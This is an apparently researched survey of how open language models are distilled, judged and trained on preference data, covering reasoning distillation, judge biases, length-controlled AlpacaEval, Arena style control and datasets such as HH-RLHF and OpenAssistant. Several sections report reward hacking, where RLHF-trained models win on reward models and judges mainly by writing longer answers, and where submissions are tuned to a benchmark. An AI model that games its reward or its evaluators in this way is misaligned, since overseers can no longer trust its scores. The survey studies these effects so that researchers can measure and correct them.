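In 2025, much stronger evidence came from models that write long reasoning traces, in which they try approaches, check results and correct themselves before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its open-weight model R1 to do this, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company then used R1 to generate 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, with no reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

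DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter base model. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, so it learned more from imitating R1 than from its own trial and error. If reasoning were fully present in the base model and only needed drawing out, one might expect the two methods to produce more similar scores.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtained a large gain from very little data. They began with 59,000 questions and removed every one that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 that covered 50 subjects and tended to need long reasoning. The teacher was Google's proprietary Gemini Flash Thinking. After 26 minutes of fine-tuning on 16 processors, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant went from solving 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 to solving 15. Training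 on all 59,000 examples did not help substantially more, but training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave much worse results.

Only 53.6% of the teacher's solutions in s1's training data were correct. The team deliberately kept the wrong ones to teach the model the process of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets s1's result as proof that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues) also reports notable gains from fewer than 920 examples.

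This interpretation works best for large models and moderately hard problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen assistants of several sizes on the 1,000 s1 examples and compared them with DeepSeek's students, which had learned from 800,000:

| Student size | MATH, 1,000 examples | MATH, 800,000 examples | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
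| 1.5B | 42.6% | 81.8% | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| 7B | 74.0% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| 14B | 79.4% | 90.4% | 23.3% | 58.6% |
| 32B | 87.0% | 91.4% | 36.7% | 83.3% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems that are easier on average than AIME's, 1,000 examples gave the 32-billion-parameter student most of the benefit. The smallest student scored about half of what it could with a much larger dataset, and on AIME every student fell far short of the larger dataset's results. The comparison is flawed because DeepSeek's two smallest Qwen students started from versions that already specialised in mathematics, and because AIME has so few problems that a score can easily move by ten points. Still, the gaps at 1.5 billion parameters are too wide for either flaw to explain easily. A small model seems to need many demonstrations of reasoning because it starts with less reasoning ability.

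### How much of the gain in reasoning is style?

R1's traces are full of phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check", and *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student's use of such expressions closely resembled R1's. The students might therefore be imitating the appearance of careful thought, as the 2023 models imitated the appearance of a good answer.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to separate style from substance. From 17,000 successful traces they identified four stages, in which a model frames the problem, explores, verifies and draws a conclusion, and the stock phrases that mark a move from one to another. They then told GPT-4o, which does not normally reason in this way, to write solutions with the same stages and phrases. They fine-tuned three assistants on about 18,000 of these imitation traces and, separately, on the same number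 from R1. In two further versions of the data, they altered GPT-4o's traces to end in wrong answers and stripped R1's traces out entirely, leaving only questions and answers. On a sample of 500 MATH problems, the models scored as follows:

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
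| GPT-4o traces with wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o traces | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| R1 traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

The models learned little from questions and answers alone, consistent with the 2023 findings. Training on GPT-4o's traces gave the two smaller models about 90% of the gain they got from R1's, but gave the 32-billion-parameter model only about half. Models that reason better may have more to learn from the substance of an expert's work.

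Traces with wrong answers still helped, but Lippmann and Yang explicitly decline to conclude that content is irrelevant, because the altered traces still contained correct reasoning up to the final answer. The ordinary GPT-4o traces also had content beyond style, since the team had kept only those that reached the right answer.

The AIME scores are more surprising. After training on GPT-4o's traces, the Qwen model solved 14 of the 30 problems, while GPT-4o solved 5, even with the same instructions about stages and phrases. Gudibande and colleagues had expected the teacher's ability to be a rough ceiling for imitation. The student far exceeded it, so it cannot have copied the ability from its teacher. It must have already had much of the necessary mathematics, and learned a way of working that used it.

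"Style" therefore means something different in the two debates. Putting a false statement about REINFORCE in a numbered list doesn't make it true, but when a model writes "Wait, let me check", what follows is usually a check that can change the answer. Muennighoff's team demonstrated this with budget forcing, in which a program stops the model from ending its reasoning and inserts the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the program added "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and found three. Budget forcing raised the model's AIME score from 15 problems to 17.

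Students may still acquire this manner without learning when to use it. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, a 2026 study of 14 models, compared the length of models' reasoning on a problem with how hard people find that problem. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher models but much weaker for students trained on the teachers' traces. These students copied the length of the reasoning without matching it to difficulty. Yang, Huang and colleagues raise a related doubt in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* about small models fine-tuned on mathematics, whose results are brittle when the problems are altered. A higher score on a familiar benchmark may come partly from learning the expected format.

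### When a teacher's answers make a student worse

By 2026, the students in such experiments were usually capable assistants that had already gone through extensive post-training, so imitation could make them worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated earlier comparisons of different teachers and added a missing baseline, the student's score before any imitation. The students were Qwen assistants with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on worked solutions to MATH problems. Imitation lowered their mathematics scores in most cases, so the earlier experiments had largely ranked teachers by how much they harmed the student.

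Muennighoff and colleagues had improved a Qwen assistant of the same generation by training it on a teacher's solutions, so imitation itself cannot be the problem. The choice of questions is a likely reason for the difference. Muennighoff and colleagues discarded every question the student could already solve. The experiments that Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated used only questions that both teachers being compared had solved, and one of those teachers had just 3 billion parameters. Such data would mostly show a strong student another way to solve problems it can already solve.

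Kajitsuka and colleagues do not identify the exact cause of the damage. They list several possibilities, including forgetting, a mismatch between the teacher's style and the student's, and teacher solutions that are worse than the data from the student's own post-training. Models with fewer parameter updates lost less, which suggests that long training may simply have moved a well-tuned model away from a good state. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (ICML 2026) gives more weight to style. It found that a stronger model's polished solutions often received higher quality scores than a small model's own, but training on them could make the small model worse at mathematics. The paper proposes that the way the stronger model expresses its solutions makes them hard for the small model to learn, even where the logic is better.

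The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A student model that has only adopted an awkward writing style should recover after brief training on its own earlier answers, but one that has lost mathematical ability would need to relearn it. In either case, alignment researchers who fine-tune a model on another model's answers to make it safer, and then see its reasoning get worse, may blame the safety training for a loss caused by using another model's writing.

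Several studies had reported that a very strong teacher can be too advanced for a small student. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks from Big-Bench Hard where the teachers led the students by more than 30 percentage points on average, so the students had plenty to learn. Each teacher could now contribute every example it had solved. Imitation helped consistently on 11 of the 15 tasks when the two teachers differed in size, and on 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning.

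The weaker teacher produced better small students in 8 of the 11 tasks in the first comparison but only 2 of the 10 in the second. Where one teacher was far better at the task, as with sorting words alphabetically, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of this advantage came from the stronger teacher solving more problems and so supplying more correct examples. The advice to check first that imitation helps at all, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if the difference between teachers is large, is sensible, though the test sets were small and most results come from single training runs.

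A student that matches its teacher's score may still have lost something that the score does not measure. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, writes the mistaken inference as

m(S) ≈ m(T) ⟹ c(S) ≈ c(T)

where S is the student, T the teacher, m the benchmark score and c some other capability, such as knowing when to express doubt or where to refuse. Nothing in the training guarantees the second half. Wang cites a method for testing imitation models of code that found differences of up to 62% in behaviour between students and teachers, which accuracy scores had missed. This also qualifies the encouraging result on toxicity from 2023. A lower average toxicity score shows that a student often refuses as its teacher does, and says little about unusual requests near the boundary between what the teacher accepts and what it refuses.

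### Which part of the 2023 conclusion survives?

The claim about knowledge has held up best. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, about three times GPT-4o's share. Despite training on 800,000 samples from R1, the same student scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, while GPT-4o scored 49.9%. AIME requires only school mathematics and long, careful reasoning, but a question about an unfamiliar reaction requires chemistry that a small model may never have learned.

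Recent results show that imitation can improve problem solving in at least some domains. Gudibande and colleagues listed mathematics and coding, along with factual knowledge, as things imitation had failed to teach, but the student models of 2025 improved greatly at mathematics and coding. This is compatible with the original paper, in which imitation succeeded when the training data targeted a specific task. Written mathematical reasoning is also targeted data, and it is especially informative.

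Its advice to invest in better base models also looks sound. The 1,000 examples of s1 worked on a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024 but did far less for smaller ones. After its success with imitation, DeepSeek still expected further advances to require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The warning about evaluation applies most directly to alignment research. In 2023, crowdworkers could not tell a model that had learned ChatGPT's layout from one that had learned its facts, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. Many later experiments on open models still relied on a model judge to compare training methods.

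## How does style mislead the judges of open models?

Researchers usually compare open assistants by asking a judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The judges are users on the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and a language model, originally GPT-4, in the benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Both kinds of judge tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers, much as crowdworkers overrated imitation models that had picked up ChatGPT's layout. A training method that only makes answers longer can therefore look like an improvement.

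### From a prompt to a win rate

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena came from the team behind Vicuna. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. The base model LLaMA-13B gave three nearly identical lines about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 received both conversations in a single prompt, with instructions to consider factors including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. It wrote a short explanation and picked Vicuna.

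MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. For each pair of models, the judge compares their answers twice, in opposite orders. A model wins only if the judge picks it both times, and a split verdict counts as a tie. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In a cheaper version, GPT-4 sees one model's answers at a time and scores them from 1 to 10.

AlpacaEval, from the Stanford group behind Alpaca, compares every model with the same opponent on 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities over all 805 instructions. For example, a model that gets 0.9 on one instruction and 0.2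 on another has a win rate of 55% on those two.

Chatbot Arena users type whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models, vote, and then learn which models they were. Since models face different opponents, the site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes and gives each model one score. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

Model judges became popular because they are cheap and seemed to agree with people. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with expert judges, mostly graduate students, 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, these figures fall to 66% and 63%. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Two copies of an open model that differ in one training step are usually close in quality, so the lower end of that range is more relevant to alignment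 experiments.

### Position, length and self-preference

Zheng's team tested several biases separately. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get pairs of very similar answers, then checked whether a judge changed its verdict when they swapped the order. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

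| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever answer came first | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |

The position test was deliberately hard, and even people could not always tell the answers apart. Position bias is also fairly easy to correct by running both orders or randomizing the order. Length bias is harder to correct because length is part of the answer. GPT-4 did well on the padded lists, but the padding added nothing new, whereas long answers normally add at least some detail.

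The evidence on self-preference was less clear. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues said they had too little data to tell whether the bias was real. In a later comparison by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while two other judges gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a higher win rate than the other judges did, so self-preference explains only part of the difference. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

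*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses a better design, which measures how much higher a judge rates a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. This removes preferences that the judge shares with the control judges, such as one for long answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites findings that judges also favour models from their own family and models that function similarly to them. This matters for open models when one model serves as both teacher and judge.

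A high score from a model judge may also be a poor measure of a model's knowledge. Zheng's team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on just 3,000 ShareGPT conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. A version trained on the full dataset, with 77 times as many tokens, scored nearly the same, at 6.00. But on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it scored 47.1, compared with 37.3 for the version trained on 3,000 conversations. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' preferences more broadly, with a large collection of more concrete measures of alignment, and found no correlation.

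GPT-4 could also be misled when judging answers to questions it was able to solve. In a test with ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference.

### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Dubois's team asked what AlpacaEval's win rates would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

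P(judge prefers m) = sigmoid( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here m is the tested model and b is its opponent. The first term is the general difference in quality between them. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so an extra paragraph matters less when an answer is already much longer. The third term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, the team sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for every instruction and averages the results.

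Suppose a new training method makes answers one standard deviation longer but no better. The first and third terms are zero. If φ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, so the method appears to win sigmoid(0.61), or about 65%, of comparisons. Setting the length term to zero gives the correct win rate, 50%.

Dubois's team found a very similar effect in a real model, GPT-4 Turbo. They told it to answer with as much detail as possible and compared these answers with the ones it gave under the usual prompt. The detailed version won 64.3% of the time before the correction and 51.6% after it. A version told to be concise won 22.9% of the time before and 41.9% after. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

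The correction also reversed some rankings. One open model, built on Mistral and trained with DPO, generated 16 answers to each instruction and submitted the one a reward model ranked highest. Its answers were nearly twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's.

| Model | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral with DPO, best of 16 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.0% | 40.4% |

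Open models trained with RLHF dropped the most places in the rankings. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open developers having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias, intentionally or not.

Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With so few models, the improvement was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). Arena's users also favour long answers, so a likely reason for the closer match is that GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward length was even stronger than theirs.

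The regression can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were already good and about as long as the opponent's. The regression then attributed the bad answers' losses to their shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ brought it down to 12.2%. Even without gaming, the method can't distinguish padding from useful detail, because it uses only the number of characters or words and the verdict.

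Newer judges still favour longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* compared twelve of them with people in November 2026. Across thirteen breakdowns of the results, the judges chose the longer answer between 57% and 74% of the time on average, and in eleven of the breakdowns most judges favoured longer answers more than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) adds that a preference for formatting could put models at a disadvantage if their training text contained less markdown, the notation for headings, bold type and lists.

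### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's organisers adopted a similar correction for human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: the length of the answers and their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then normalised. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

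Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. With all four features included, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

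LMSYS acknowledged that this analysis is observational. A model that reasons step by step may write more and also be right more often, and the regression would then attribute some of its accuracy to length. Randomised experiments that change only an answer's style would settle this, and LMSYS said it hoped to run them. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone.

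Human voters have some of the same biases as model judges. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to its regression for each bias.

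### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Style control does not correct for how developers choose the models they submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

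Every score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. Singh's team demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models scored between those two results. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

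LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the first two scores were within each other's margin of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from that noise. LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues put the gain from private testing at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, depending on how much they assumed the versions would differ. LMArena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in.

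Even after new votes remove the effect of luck, a developer still gains an advantage by choosing the version that Arena's users like best. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable only if users' preferences are a good measure of quality. In April 2025, LMArena acknowledged that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version to Arena.

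Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer could gain from Arena's data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with different shares of Arena conversations in the training data, and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
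| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objected that GPT-4o had judged these answers, so the experiment did not show that the model would do better with human voters. But the result is directly relevant to the many researchers who use ArenaHard to evaluate open models, because training on similar prompts doubled the score without any gain in academic knowledge.

The two sides also disagreed about how much of the site's data open models received, though their numbers largely agree. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and said the paper had wrongly reported 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open models and another 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% in total. As of October 2026, Arena still allows developers to test several private versions under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, but it marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

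### Length bias in reward models

Since July 2026, Arena has also used reward models based on millions of its users' preferences to rank models, according to its *Product Changelog*. A reward model can learn from its preference pairs to score longer answers higher. When researchers use such a reward model in RLHF, the assistant learns to write longer answers.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent gain comes from longer answers. The team trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three public preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. The team grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the reward model's scores before and after RLHF within each range.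 Length can explain little or none of an increase within a range.

They also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length, whatever they said. OpenAI models, standing in for human judges, compared the results with the SFT model:

| Dataset | Mean length before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
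|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |

On WebGPT, length accounted for almost the entire gain in reward, though this estimate is rough because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model, 15% of the gain was not due to length.

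The simulated judges may have favored longer answers themselves, but that cannot fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the SFT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained with the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty kept the model from filling space with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive instead. Rewarding length alone may therefore have produced some real improvement, but the learned reward models were still hardly more useful than a formula based only on length.

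The preference data had only a mild bias towards length, with the longer answer winning in 56% of WebGPT pairs and 60% of Stack pairs. The reward models amplified this bias, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 among answers to the same WebGPT question. Singhal's team found that the reward models' predictions stayed uncertain for most pairs and that the models learned mainly from a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer had usually won.

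Removing the imbalance from the WebGPT data eliminated the correlation with length but also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62 after the same change.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (2024) gives researchers a quick way to test a reward model before they devote computation to RLHF. Each item is a preference pair, and the reward model is correct if it gives the chosen answer the higher score. The 2,985 prompts cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs contrast working code with buggy code, and others contain answers designed to mislead a judge.

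*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse RLHF results. Choosing the highest-scoring model in this group could therefore produce a worse assistant than choosing one ranked lower.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from new prompts written by people, whereas most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from existing evaluations. Its 1,865 items cover factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions, staying on topic and prompts with several equally good answers. In every group except the last, the reward model has to rank one good answer above three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because of this format. A model that ranks the good answer above any single bad one 90% of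 the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its mistakes were independent.

Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new test correlate highly with performance in later use, which would correct the main weakness of the first version. But even with a high correlation across many reward models, the more accurate of two may not train the better assistant. In Singhal's Stack experiment, balancing the data for length reduced the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 62%, yet the assistant trained with it beat the standard RLHF assistant in 57% of comparisons. Its answers were also much shorter, averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, so a judge's preference for length cannot explain the win.

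## Where do public preference datasets come from, and how good are their labels?

Some public preference datasets record the choices of paid or volunteer raters, and others record scores from a strong language model. Neither source is very reliable. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, when guessing would have given 50%. Raters for different datasets also disagree, with some preferring that a model refuse a dangerous request and others preferring that it comply. Reward models learn whatever predicts the label, as they did with response length, so the choice of dataset can determine an experiment's result.

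### HH-RLHF

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, named for "helpful and harmless", is the oldest of these datasets still in wide use. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk with Anthropic's models, nearly all of which had 52 billion parameters. At every turn the crowdworker saw two answers and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

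Anthropic collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for advice or for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The public version, released under the MIT licence, labels the less harmful answer as the better one.

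The harmlessness conversations got worse as they went on because they always continued from the harmful answer, while the helpfulness conversations got better. This let crowdworkers trick the models thoroughly, but Bai and colleagues believe it also made a model that was both helpful and harmless harder to train. They advise others to continue from the better answer.

The data came in three batches. The first had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons of answers from a model trained only to respond as if it had been prompted with examples of good conversations. The second had 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 for harmlessness, and its answers were usually the best of 16 from a model, as chosen by a reward model. The third had 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness, and used models trained with RLHF. Nearly all the harmlessness labels therefore compare answers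 from the project's earliest model.

At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. Bai's team chose which workers to keep by reading their conversations, without checking their preference labels, because it assumed that people who write well also judge well. It also let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The 63% agreement comes from a later check of about 320 comparisons, which may have been harder than average, since the reward model also did worse on them than on the full test set.

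A simple model shows what 63% could mean. Suppose every pair has one answer that really is better, and two raters each find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 63% gives a p of about 75%, so about one label in four would be wrong. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73% of the time, which gives a p of about 84%.

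These random errors do limited damage because they partly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons. That may be why the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Errors that many raters share do not cancel out. For example, Bai's team told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work.

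The reward models had a similar weakness. On a separate test, their few confident mistakes all favoured a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the preferred answer explained American presidential elections fluently but wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270, the number needed to win. Anthropic's researchers wrote that answer, so it differed from the model-written text in the training data.

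### OpenAssistant Conversations

Volunteers both wrote and judged the answers in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023). More than 13,500 of them contributed through a website that split the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others replied as the assistant, and others answered those replies as the user. This produced a tree of messages in which every path from the opening prompt is a possible conversation.

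Other volunteers checked each message for spam, rated its quality and ranked competing assistant replies. Under the guidelines, they were to put accuracy and helpfulness first, ignore length, and rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above a wrong one. Volunteers earned points for their work and more points if others ranked it highly. Writing prompts was so popular that the project used a lottery to choose which prompts to continue.

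The project generally aimed to collect three rankings of each set of replies, and merged them with a voting method called ranked pairs. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. A and B each beat C by three votes to none, and A beats B by two to one. The method accepts these results in order from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. None conflict here, so the merged order is A, B, C.

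Merging also hides disagreement. If the three volunteers had ranked the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each reply would beat one rival by two votes to one and lose to the other. The method would have to discard one of these three results, and the final order would depend on how it broke the tie. The merged ranks would look the same as if all three had agreed.

OpenAssistant Conversations contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish. Spanish is common because well-known members of the Spanish-speaking machine learning community publicised the project. Of the dataset's 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt. The 10,968 complete trees, which Köpf's team recommends for most purposes, hold 92,365 messages.

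A small number of active volunteers wrote much of the material. Of the 270 people who answered a survey on the project's Discord server, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The survey probably overrepresents the most active members, but their preferences also have the most influence on the data. The team banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's answers and deleted messages with telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but acknowledged that it would have missed some of these answers.

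Köpf and colleagues trained several assistants on the data. "Top-ranked" in this table means that the model learned only from the best-ranked conversations, and "mixed" means that the team added other instruction datasets:

| Model | Average on standard benchmarks | Rating from model judges | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B, SFT | 68.0 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, RLHF | 68.5 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
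| Falcon 40B, SFT, top-ranked | 74.0 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, SFT, mixed | 74.4 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Model judges rated the top-ranked Falcon model above ChatGPT, though it solved 9% of the coding problems and ChatGPT solved 72%. Although people wrote its training data, the Falcon model showed the same gap as the imitation models of 2023 between how good its answers seemed and what it could do.

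The team's claim that its models consistently outperformed their base models is slightly too strong. The smallest model, built on Pythia 12B, scored 60.28 on the standard benchmarks, while its base model scored 60.33.

RLHF raised the LLaMA model's rating and slightly improved its standard benchmark results, but its other scores did not rise. Köpf's team suspected that the reward model limited the gains because it had learned from rankings of human-written replies but had to score a model's replies. By contrast, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT's reward model on replies from its own SFT model. Köpf's team planned to test this explanation by collecting rankings of its own models' replies.

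### What can a dataset record besides a choice?

A rater may prefer an answer because it is more helpful or because it is less harmful, and a single preference label doesn't record which. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers ranked the same two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked whether each answer was safe across 14 categories of harm. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer can rank higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. HH-RLHF cannot show such a conflict within a pair, because its crowdworkers judged each pair on only one of the two criteria.

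For Nvidia's HelpSteer (2023), annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity instead of choosing between answers. Researchers can therefore reward correctness without rewarding length. For HelpSteer2 (2024), Nvidia had at least three people rate each answer. A later addition recorded which of two answers annotators preferred, how strongly, and their written reasons. HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has about 40,000 such comparisons, covering coding, science and a range of languages.

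PRISM links each person's ratings to a profile of their background. Kirk, Bartolo and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In one record from *prism alignment*, a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a participant asked what could be done about wealth inequality. The scores include 95 for fluency, 86 for factuality and 28 for creativity. The participant added that shorter blocks of text would be nice, as long as they contained enough information.

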